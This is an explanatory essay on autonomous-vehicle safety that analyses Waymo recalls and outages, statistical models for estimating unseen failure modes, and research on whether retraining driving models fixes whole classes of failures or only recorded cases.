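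The software detected the floodwater but made the wrong decision about it. The combination of floodwater and a fast road seems to have been new. The software may have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if it stopped in fast traffic, but this is a guess, because Waymo left the space for the cause blank. There is no sign of a regression. The recall covered systems produced since March 2022, and Waymo estimated that all 3,791 of them had the defect. A storm over one city could therefore have led many cars to make the same error on the same day.

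On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. In ISO 21448's terms, the scenario became known but stayed hazardous, though the cars would encounter it less often. The weather controls might still miss flooding from a burst water main on a dry day. In its letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

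### Stalled cars in a power cut

The power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 affected nearly a third of the city and at one point left 130,000 customers without electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending rides. Its cars were back on the road by Sunday afternoon.

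Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars can recognise a dark traffic signal and treat it as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road. Waymo had introduced these checks in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

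A hypothetical queue shows why the smaller power cuts were poor evidence. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute together. At 30 requests a minute, the cars hardly wait. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes. The system could pass any number of tests below 40 requests a minute, and none would show what happens above that rate. Real queues may be worse, because a stalled car can block others that then need help too. Robotaxis did block other robotaxis that night, and according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), this is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car as independent.

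This failure may have been new only in its scale. Waymo already knew that a car could wait for confirmation at a dark signal. It may not have seen hundreds of requests arrive together, although a larger fleet made this more likely and Waymo could have calculated the effect in advance. The company has since said that it is adapting the checks to its current scale. Waymo reported 7,000 successful crossings but not how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so the count isn't enough to judge how well the cars did.

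Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, described the Waymo incident as an "operational management failure" and not an apparent software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). That is mostly right, but the software's decision-making failed too. The software decides when to ask for help, and an overcautious rule produced more requests than the support staff could handle. Part of Waymo's correction was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

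The power cut also took out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had no connection. Hiring more assistants would not have helped those cars. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation.

Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a new situation for the fleet, but a large number of cars waiting for help at once would be a repeat failure, which Waymo could not reasonably call unforeseen.

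### An officer out of sight

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. The manual traffic control recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

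Waymo had encountered hand signals before. Police had directed traffic by hand during the San Francisco power cut eleven months earlier, and the car in the collision had at first interpreted the officer's signal correctly. According to NHTSA, as reported by the Chinese news outlet 界面 in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car with the defect may stop for an officer's signal and then fail to stay stopped. The difficulty was continuing to obey an instruction after the person who gave it was out of view.

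It is harder to tell whether detection or judgement failed. A truck blocked the cameras' view of the officer, so losing sight of the officer was not in itself an error. The software may have stopped tracking the officer, or it may have kept tracking the officer but treated the instruction as expired. The public descriptions fit both explanations. An engineer might be able to tell from the car's records, though the distinction is less clear in a system whose parts learn together. The descriptions don't suggest that remote support failed.

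Any developer would know that entering an intersection against an officer's signal is dangerous, so the failure wasn't new as a behaviour. Its cause was probably an unusual combination of familiar things. Whether that cause was new depends on whether Waymo had ever tested its software with a hidden officer, which the company hasn't said. The recall applies to software older than an update of September 17, and Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6. If those dates mark the start and end of the same rollout, some cars kept the older software for seven weeks after a correction existed.

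Hogan lists other ways that directing traffic by hand could go wrong. The person waving a car through a red light might not be a police officer, or the officer might send the car toward a freeway that it isn't allowed to use. Hogan expects companies to meet such problems on the road and solve them one at a time, "recall by recall". That seems too pessimistic about testing, because once a simulator contains an officer and a truck, a developer can put one behind the other before a car meets them on the street.

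## Estimating the failures not yet seen

A developer may be able to estimate how often its cars will fail in ways they never have before, even though it cannot list those failures. This residual failure rate is the rate that would remain if the developer corrected every known failure mode. It depends on how many unknown modes there are and how rare each one is. Two fleets with the same failure rate today can differ so much in their unknown modes that one needs few further corrections while the other needs many.

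### How correction lowers the failure rate

Suppose the software starts with N failure modes, and each one occurs at random at its own constant rate of r per mile. When a mode first appears, the developer corrects it perfectly and breaks nothing else. By the same reasoning as in the clean-run rule, a mode with rate r has a chance of e^(−rt) of not having appeared after t miles. If it hasn't appeared, it still adds r to the failure rate, and otherwise it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore r·e^(−rt), and the expected residual rate of the whole system is the sum over all modes:

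λ(t) = Σ r·e^(−rt)

One system could have ten failure modes that each occur once per million miles, while another has 10,000 that each occur once per billion miles. Both would start at one failure per 100,000 miles.

| Miles driven | Ten modes | 10,000 modes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 million | 1 per 272,000 miles | 1 per 100,100 miles |
| 10 million | 1 per 2.2 billion miles | 1 per 101,000 miles |
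| 100 million | Practically none | 1 per 110,500 miles |
| 1 billion | Practically none | 1 per 272,000 miles |

After 10 million miles, the ten-mode system is almost free of failures, and the 10,000-mode system has improved by only about 1%, even though its developer has made about 100 corrections, compared with ten for the other system. A long list of corrected failures is therefore weak evidence of progress, and may even be a bad sign. This comparison is scaled down from one in Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), which extends to a billion test miles.

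Real software probably has both common and rare failure modes. A system with all 10,010 of the modes above would start at one failure per 50,000 miles and improve to almost one per 100,000 within 5 million miles, but by 20 million miles it would reach only one per 102,000. Extrapolating from the first 5 million miles would therefore greatly overestimate its later reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show a milder slowdown in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explain this the same way as in the model. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and correcting it lowers the failure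 rate by less.

### A worst-case bound

Nobody knows the rate of every mode, so the sum can't be calculated. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit that requires only the number of modes.

Take a single mode, hold the mileage t fixed, and ask which value of r makes its contribution r·e^(−rt) as large as possible. The derivative with respect to r is e^(−rt)·(1 − rt), which is zero when r = 1/t. Substituting that back gives a contribution of 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No mode can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate, so N modes together can contribute no more than N times as much:

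λ(t) ≤ N/(e·t)

The limit exists because a frequent failure mode has almost certainly appeared already, while a very rare one adds little to the failure rate even if it remains. The modes that add the most are in between, with a rate of about one failure in the distance driven so far.

With 1,000 modes and 100 million miles, the bound is 1,000 / (2.718 × 100,000,000), or about one failure per 272,000 miles. The true expected rate would reach this bound only if every mode had a rate of exactly one failure per 100 million miles. The bound can be too loose to be useful. For the 10,000-mode system at 10 million miles, it is one failure per 2,700 miles, far worse than the system's initial failure rate.

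By the same formula, a fleet must drive N·M/e miles to guarantee an average of M miles between failures. With 1,000 modes and a target of one failure per 10 million miles, that is about 3.7 billion miles, or more than 13 times what Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026.

*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) later tightened the bound by using the likely distribution of fault rates. Reaching a given piece of code usually takes a series of branches, each with its own probability, and a product of many such factors tends towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the fault rates form a bell curve. This replaces e in the formula with about 2.5σ, where σ is the spread of the bell curve. The paper puts σ at 2 or 3 for complex software, which would raise the example from 272,000 miles between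 failures to roughly 500,000 to 750,000. Failure rates in driving may have a similar shape, because a rare traffic situation also tends to need several conditions at once, but this analogy would need checking.

#### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the roads stay the same, that the developer corrects each failure mode the first time it appears, and that corrections introduce no new failures. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens when each assumption is false.

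If the fleet moves into a new kind of driving, its earlier miles don't lower the bound for the modes that occur only there. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 modes can occur only on freeways, where the fleet has driven 2 million miles. The bound for those modes is one failure per 27,000 freeway miles.

If the developer needs to see a failure mode d times before correcting it, the bound becomes d times worse. With d = 3, it would fall from 272,000 miles to 91,000.

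A bad correction introduces a new failure mode, and the miles driven with that mode count only from the day of the update. Bishop and Bloomfield consider this a minor problem in the long run, because the new mode eventually has almost as many miles as the old ones. That seems too optimistic for a company that keeps updating its software, since some of its modes will always be recent. Littlewood and Strigini are more worried, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. In their view, only a long run without a failure caused by the fix can give confidence in it.

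The theory did reasonably well when Bishop and Bloomfield compared it with failure data from ordinary software. In an experiment on a set of programs with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted bound, and the one that was far shorter was caused by a faulty correction. In a family of telephone exchanges, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the bound, but this average dropped when new exchanges with different patterns of use came into service.

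#### Where does N come from?

For ordinary code, engineers can estimate the number of faults from the length of the program. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) gives less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code as good practice. Neural networks have no equivalent estimate, because their behaviour comes from trained weights.

The sorting problem makes this worse. In this model, a mode has to be whatever a single correction removes. If a correction teaches the car to leave room for bicycles in general, failures involving garbage trucks, delivery vans and moving vans belong to one mode. If it works only for garbage trucks, they are three modes. N therefore depends on both the software and how well the developer corrects it.

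The bound is perhaps more useful when rearranged to give a minimum for N, which is e times the distance driven divided by the current distance between failures. By the 130th failure in Littlewood and Strigini's example, the total testing time was 70 times the estimated time to the next failure. If the model holds, the system must have started with at least 191 faults, of which at least 60 had not yet caused a failure. A fleet operator could do the same calculation, counting only the first failure of each kind.

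### What share of failures will be new?

The Good-Turing estimate does not require N. It divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If a fleet has had 200 failures and 60 of them were of kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 60/200, or 30%.

We can see why by removing each of the 200 failures from the record in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. It will be missing in exactly 60 cases. So 30% of the failures would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, and the next failure has about the same chance of being new. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) restates Good's underlying result in terms of species: the chance that the next observation is a new species equals the combined frequency of all species not yet seen.

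The number of modes seen exactly once gives an estimate of the residual rate. If nobody has corrected anything, the expected number of such modes after t miles is Σ rt·e^(−rt). Dividing by t gives the residual rate, Σ r·e^(−rt). If the 200 failures occurred over 20 million miles, the 60 modes seen once imply a residual rate of 60 failures per 20 million miles, or one per 333,000 miles.

A related formula by Good and Toulmin estimates how many new kinds of failure will appear if observation continues. The estimate for the next 200 failures is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. If 60 kinds were seen once, 20 twice and 10 three times, and the remaining failures belong to a few common kinds, the estimate is roughly 50 new kinds.

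Software testers already use Good-Turing for fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In an example from *STADS* (2018), the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path through the program was 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing. That is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new security flaw. Fuzzing suits the method well because the tester can leave the program unchanged throughout and a computer can decide whether two paths are the same, neither of which is true of a robotaxi fleet.

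#### How correction distorts the estimate

If the developer corrects every mode perfectly on its first appearance, no mode can appear twice, so the estimate is always 100%. This is correct, since the next failure is bound to be new, but it doesn't show how soon that failure will happen. Dividing the number of single occurrences by miles driven doesn't help either. After 10 million miles, the ten-mode system would have ten single occurrences, which gives an estimate of one failure per million miles when the true rate is one per 2.2 billion.

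To get around this, a developer can keep an old version of the software unchanged, run it in simulation on newly recorded drives, and count its failures. This estimates the residual rate for the old version, provided the simulation is good enough to show the failures. A simpler option is to count only the failure modes that first appeared in recent driving. If the latest 10 million miles revealed 30 new modes, the residual rate over that stretch was about one failure per 333,000 miles. Over time, this count would fall steeply for the ten-mode system and stay almost flat for the 10,000-mode system, so the developer could also use it to tell which kind of system they have.

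#### How sorting distorts it

A reviewer might look again at the 60 single failures and decide that 40 of them belong to kinds that had already occurred several times. The estimate would drop from 30% to 10% without any change to the cars. Sorting failures into finer kinds would raise the estimate, so the sorting rule has to be fixed in advance here too.

Failures that come in clusters cause a similar problem. Suppose a power cut makes 300 cars stall in one evening, and stalling was already a familiar kind of failure. The record now holds 500 failures, still with 60 single occurrences, so the estimate falls to 12% even though nothing about the unknown failures has changed. Counting the 300 stalls as one event would be better, though it is not always obvious which failures belong together.

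### The rare faults in IBM's software

We need data to tell whether a real system is more like the ten-mode example or the 10,000-mode one. In 1984, Edward Adams published the classic analysis, which covered faults that customers reported in IBM software from 1975 to 1980. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of these faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

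Later accounts disagree on the share. Ladkin also gives one third, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives "over 60%", even though Strigini is a co-author. The higher figure may include some faults that were slightly less rare. Either way, a large share of IBM's faults were extremely rare.

These faults need not have caused a large part of the failures. Ladkin concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures, but he seems to confuse a share of faults with a share of failures. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, summarise Adams's finding as almost the opposite, that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures. One fault that causes a failure every five years causes as many failures as 1,000 faults that each cause one every 5,000 years. Zhao and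 colleagues therefore warn against judging a testing method by how many faults it finds. A method that found only 5,000-year faults could take up engineers' time while barely making the cars safer.

Adams's data therefore partly support the worry about rare failures. Complex software can contain a great many rare faults, but the common ones mattered most to IBM's customers. Rare faults may matter more to a robotaxi company, because a failure can kill someone and the fleet is large. A 5,000-year fault would appear about every 15 months in 4,000 cars running around the clock, and about every three months in 20,000.

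### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman has argued since 2018 that driving has too many rare hazards for repeated correction to be enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if rare events make up a large part of the total even though each one is very unlikely. The argument can be set out like this:

1. The situations that the software would mishandle are very numerous and individually rare, and together they carry a large part of the risk.
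2. Correction removes only the failure modes that the developer has already seen.
3. Therefore the total risk falls slowly, even if every correction works.

This describes the 10,000-mode system. Koopman also draws a stronger conclusion, that the risk may level off while it is still unacceptable. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a "drive/fail/fix" process might therefore never reach acceptable safety. This stronger conclusion also depends on how high the risk is when progress slows, which the shape of the tail doesn't determine.

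#### Are the failures really so many and so rare?

Koopman's examples in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* are mainly combinations of ordinary things. A pedestrian with a hand on a fixed stop sign is waiting to cross, but a worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole wants the car to stay where it is until the sign turns to "slow". Training data will contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not enough of the combinations that change what the car should do.

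These examples make it very plausible that unusual situations have a heavy tail. They don't show that failures do, because the software may handle most unusual situations correctly. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes driving conditions as long-tailed and potentially heavy-tailed, but adds that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development. Koopman's own slides from 2018 have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

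Koopman now calls anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, and counts every driving mistake as one unless the equipment was faulty. This is reasonable advice for engineers, but it means that any failure can be counted as evidence of a long tail of rare failures. Stopped school buses are not rare, so when a fleet keeps failing around them, the more likely explanation is that the correction didn't work, which is a different problem from having too many failure modes to find.

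A heavy tail of rare failures would produce a plateau like the recent one in Waymo's injury record, but so could other causes. Many of the remaining crashes seem to be ones in which another driver hits the robotaxi from behind, and correcting the robotaxi's software can prevent only some of these. Waymo was also entering new areas during that period, which would bring new failures whether or not the tail is heavy.

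#### Can retraining remove failures nobody has seen?

The second premise is that each correction removes one failure mode and doesn't affect the rest. Retraining might also reduce other failures, because a model that learns to handle one strange obstacle may get better at handling others.

Corrections that remove whole families of failure modes could bring a large gain. Suppose the 10,000 modes fall into 100 families of 100, and correcting any member removes its whole family. Each family then appears once per 10 million miles. After 10 million miles, the system would fail once per 272,000 miles, compared with once per 101,000 if each correction removed only one mode. Correcting one mode at a time would take a billion miles to reach the same failure rate.

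Retraining could also make things worse. A regression that occurs once per million miles does as much harm as 1,000 of the rare modes. By 10 million miles the developer has corrected only about 100 of those, so one such regression would add about ten times the harm that the corrections removed.

Koopman doubts that retraining reliably fixes even the failure it targets, and speculates that end-to-end systems make such fixes harder. The heavy-tail argument depends strongly on whether corrections generalise, and answering that requires evidence from actual corrections.

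Testing in simulation can also reveal failure modes before they occur on the road, so "already seen" has to include failures seen in tests. This weakens the second premise but doesn't remove it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the "pesticide paradox", the idea in software testing that a program debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

#### Can caution make unknown failures harmless?

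A car can stay safe in a situation it can't interpret if it detects that something is odd and slows down, stops or asks a remote assistant for help. In the 10,000-mode system, a fallback that made 90% of the unseen failures harmless would cut the failure rate after 10 million miles from one per 101,000 miles to one per million, without correcting any more modes.

This objection largely restates Koopman's own proposal. In the 2018 post, Koopman already called for cars that can detect a surprise and stay safe while uncertain. The more recent essay describes remote assistance as the industry's way of handling the tail. Koopman says there that it works only if the car knows when to ask, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time and control to resolve it, and the assistant's own mistakes are rare enough. If each of these four conditions held 95% of the time, independently of the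 others, remote assistance would work 81% of the time, and the system would have one harmful failure per 545,000 miles.

Detecting when to ask for help is probably the weakest part of this approach, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the floodwater and slowed down, but then drove on. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it was during the San Francisco power cut, when cars waited in the road for answers. Still, having the car ask for help seems the best reply to the heavy-tail argument, since the developer doesn't have to find each failure first. The developer has to measure how often the car detects that it is in trouble, rather than the number of unknown failure modes.

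### Fitting the models to driving data

Few published studies since 2025 appear to have fitted a model with many separate failure modes to robotaxi data. Zhao and colleagues reviewed statistical studies of self-driving safety. The studies in their table that used real data fitted overall trends to disengagements, the occasions when a test car left automated mode. The Waymo data in those studies stop in 2019, before Waymo drove most of its driverless miles. The models that Zhao and colleagues propose are proofs of concept.

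A proper fit would need the date, mileage, software version and failure mode for every failure, including those without a crash. The failures would also have to be sorted into modes by the same rule throughout. Recall filings are no substitute for this data, since one recall can cover many events.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the road testing that developers need under ISO 21448. Every method reviewed had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. A Continental subsidiary funded the work.

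The standard's worked example, on automatic emergency braking, treats all unintended braking as one kind of event with a constant rate, whatever the cause, instead of counting failure modes separately. A developer that counts this way doesn't need to estimate N, and the total still includes braking failures with unknown causes. But measuring a rare event takes many miles of driving, and the method misses any dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to count.

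## Correcting one case and correcting the whole class

How quickly repeated correction makes a fleet safer depends on how much each correction fixes. Suppose a company retrains its software after a car drives into a closed lane. The new version may handle only that closure and near copies of it (a case fix), or it may handle closed lanes in general, including layouts the company didn't use to make the correction (a class fix). Both fixes stop the recorded failure, so the company's records can look the same.

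### A test for a class fix

To tell whether a correction is a class fix or a case fix, the developer needs new variants of the situation, written by people who have not seen the correction or the data behind it. The developer then compares the software's failure rates on the variants and on the recorded events. If both rates are low and about equal, the correction is a class fix. If the software fails much more often on the variants, the correction is closer to a case fix.

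Suppose a developer has 50 recorded lane closures that its cars mishandled, and after retraining, the software handles all 50. An outside team then writes 200 new layouts, some with a missing sign or a closure just past a bend, and the software handles 160 of them. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 100% to 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on new layouts is about 15% to 26%, and even software that failed 15% of the time would pass 50 tests in a row only about once in 3,400 attempts.

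The old version should be tested on the same 200 layouts. If it fails on 120 and the new version fails on 40, the correction removed two-thirds of the failures, which is a large but incomplete gain. If the old version also fails on 40, retraining may have fixed nothing beyond the recorded events.

The test also needs control scenes in which the lane is open. Otherwise, software that stops whenever it detects a cone would get a perfect score.

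The failure rate at closures on the road could differ from the 20% measured on the new layouts, because test writers tend to choose hard layouts and the test counts each layout equally, however rare it is. To estimate the rate on the road, the developer would have to weight each layout by how often cars encounter it.

### Why a suite of past failures overstates reliability

Developers can keep recorded failures as a test suite and run every new version against it. This is a good way to catch old failures that return, but a poor measure of reliability, and it gets worse with use because developers keep changing the software until it passes.

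Choosing between versions can inflate the score by itself. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate versions that each handle 80% of all lane closures, and releases the one that does best on the 50 recorded ones. If their errors are independent, the best version will get about 45 out of 50, or 90%, by luck, but it will still handle only 80% of new closures. Training directly on the 50 recordings raises the score further, but may not improve the software anywhere else.

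The usual protection is a sealed set of test scenes, which the developer doesn't use for any decision about the software. Once engineers study the software's failures on the set and correct them, those scenes become part of the old suite and somebody has to write new ones.

### How developers retrain a driving model

The most direct method is to add training examples of the situation that show the correct driving. This risks shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. If every added example of a lane closure has orange cones, the model may learn to avoid cones and still drive into a lane closed by a parked truck.

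A developer can also reweight its existing data so that rare examples count more in training. This takes little work, but it adds no variety. If the data contain only three closures on bends, counting each one a hundred times may teach the model only those three bends. The rest of the data then counts for less, so the model can lose earlier skills.

Another source is interventions, the moments when a human took over. They show what to do when the software gets itself into trouble, which recordings of good human driving rarely show. This helps because a model that copies human driving compounds its errors once it leaves the situations the human drivers were in (*LaWanle*, 2026). But a human often takes over late, so the recording may teach the car to brake hard at the cones when it should have changed lanes 200 metres earlier.

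Reinforcement learning in simulation lets the model learn from its own mistakes. *DriveZero* (2026) trained a planner this way from 922,703 recorded scenes in about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. But the model learns whatever the simulator and the reward encourage, so if simulated drivers always give way, it may learn to push in. *LaWanle* leaves out tests in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, partly because CARLA's few scripted scenes let a model overfit to the simulator.

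As with any retraining, each of these methods can also cause a regression.

### Shortcuts that replace one another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) showed with images of cars that removing one shortcut can strengthen another. The model had to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. A second object, such as a fire hydrant beside a city car or a cow beside a country car, also matched in 95% of them.

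After ordinary training, the model was 97.6% accurate on images with the same mix. Its accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.3 points lower when only the object was, and 69 points lower when both were. The researchers then used a training method that aims to improve accuracy on the groups of images where the model does worst, but they gave it information only about the backgrounds. The loss from a misleading background shrank to 4.2 points, while the loss from a misleading object grew to 26.9. All four methods they tried this way had the same side effect. Their own method largely avoided it, but using that method requires knowing the kinds of shortcut in advance.

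In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the effect with a model that adds up weighted cues. In a hypothetical lane closure, a physical blockage might add 1 to the total, while cones and a warning sign might add 2 each. A missing cue subtracts the same amount as it would have added. The car stops if the total is above zero.

| Closure | Before the correction | After the model learns to ignore signs |
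|---|---|---|
| Cones and sign | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, stops | 1 + 2 = 3, stops |
| Cones, no sign | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, stops | 1 + 2 = 3, stops |
| Sign, no cones | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, stops | 1 − 2 = −1, drives on |
| Neither | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, drives on | 1 − 2 = −1, drives on |

After the correction, the car mishandles the closure with a sign and no cones, which the old version handled correctly for a bad reason. It still mishandles the closure with neither a sign nor cones, although the total there improves. If the developer also teaches the model to ignore cones, the total is 1 in every row and the car always stops.

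Alavi proves that, in this kind of model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst group of cases, even though it can lower accuracy in other groups. Neural networks trained on images showed the same pattern. A developer who stops after removing only some shortcuts may therefore see new failures and wrongly conclude that the approach is failing.

Another risk of editing training examples automatically is that some edits may be faulty. In one of Alavi's simulations with otherwise perfect data, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero. In driving, such an edit might accidentally reopen the lane but keep the label "closed". Standard techniques that stop a model from fitting every example exactly made training less sensitive to these mistakes.

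### New errors where the old version was right

A new version can have the same overall score as the old one and still fail in different places. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured this by counting "negative flips", the test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They trained the same image classifier twice on the same data. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. At that rate, a new version would have about 64 new failures in a suite of 1,000 driving tests, with almost no change in the overall score.

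Starting both versions from the same pretrained model didn't prevent negative flips. On a second set of images, 7.8% flipped. Yan and colleagues also found negative flips when the new model started from the old model's weights, as it would if a company kept retraining one driving model.

Their remedy adds a penalty whenever the new model's outputs differ from the old model's, with a larger penalty on examples the old model got right. This reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the error rate about the same, at 30.47%. Simply giving more weight to the examples the old model got right helped much less, and on the second set of images it increased the flips. The remedy probably has a drawback for a company trying to correct mistakes, because a model that stays close to its predecessor may also keep some of them.

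### A driving correction tested on new scenes

Both of those studies used still images. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran a similar experiment with driving models. They took 3D reconstructions of real streets and inserted a vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. They trained the models on 100 streets, chose between versions on 20 others, and measured the result on 20 held-out streets. Each test scene had a matching scene with the vehicle but no pedestrian.

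Each round of training included more examples of whatever the model still got wrong. After five rounds, the collision-free rate of ReCogDrive, a research model built on a vision-language model, had risen from 39% to 77% on the sealed streets. The improvement extended to new scenes but fell well short of correcting the whole class. The same team also created the training and test scenes from the same template, so the result may overstate how well the model would handle variants written by outsiders.

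When Luo and colleagues left the twin scenes out of training, the model mostly learned to brake indiscriminately. Its collision-free rate was 94%, compared with 75% for the comparable version trained with them, so a developer who looked only at collisions would have chosen it. But its progress score on streets with no pedestrian fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

Even with the twins, the model learned something narrower than avoiding pedestrians. It slowed down before reaching the parked vehicle, but its score for braking once the pedestrian appeared rose from 0.045 to only 0.185. Slowing near parked vehicles is useful, but it wouldn't help much with a pedestrian who steps out from somewhere else.

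Luo and colleagues then taught the same model to stop at stop signs. Its pedestrian score fell from 77% to as low as 67% during this training and ended at 73%. The model stopped before the line 36% of the time, compared with 67% for a copy that had skipped the pedestrian training.

The results depended heavily on the kind of test. In an open-loop test, the model only proposes a path at a fixed moment, whereas in a closed-loop test it drives. Correction raised the open-loop collision-free rate of a second model, AutoVLA, from 26% to 58%. But when AutoVLA drove in simulation, the share of runs in which it hit the pedestrian rose from 36% to 75%. Two rounds of closed-loop training reduced that share to 12%.

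The team also tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one run out of five, and the version with open-loop training in four out of five. The version with added closed-loop training, which had done best in simulation, passed safely in only two. Five runs per version are too few to rank them, since a gap as large as one versus four would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. The results are still a reason to be careful about assuming that the best version in simulation will be the best on the road.

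### Familiar scenes with one thing changed

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a CARLA benchmark, is the closest public equivalent to the test for a class fix. It has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other has the same road and traffic with one thing changed, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The benchmark tests whether a model learned the class or only the familiar cases. It doesn't test corrections, and all of its results come from simulation.

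The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. The table shows five of these models, followed by three stronger ones that *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports on the same benchmark.

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 12% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22% |
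| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 32% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 18% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |

The stronger models do better on the changed routes, but they lose about the same share of their successes as the weaker models. BridgeDrive fails one time in four on the changed routes, though it looks nearly finished on familiar routes, where it fails one time in 20.

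Construction zones gave some of the clearest evidence of shortcuts. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score for driving quality and success fell from 33 out of 100 to zero. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones instead, and without them its score fell from 100 to zero. PlanT receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so poor detection can't explain its failure. It hadn't learned to avoid whatever is blocking the lane.

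Some other changes lowered the models' scores much less. When the task was to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar ahead, the combined score of the four best models in the study fell by only 7% on average. Snow or stickers on stop signs did not affect three of those four. Scores fell most, by 54% on average, when the car had to do something it had rarely or never practised, such as wait at a completely blocked road. Corrections may therefore generalise better when the right response is already familiar and only the object is new.

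A developer can also improve results on the changed routes without retraining the driving model. The AutoAgent0 system checks each proposed path against rules and, if it rejects the path, has a general vision-language model choose another manoeuvre. Adding this system to SparseDriveV2 raised its success rate from 53% to 81% on the changed routes and from 74% to 86% on familiar ones. The researchers used some of the benchmark's routes for calibration, but the gain was just as large on 80 pairs that excluded those routes. However, choosing a new manoeuvre takes seconds, which is too slow for many emergencies, and the results come only from simulation.

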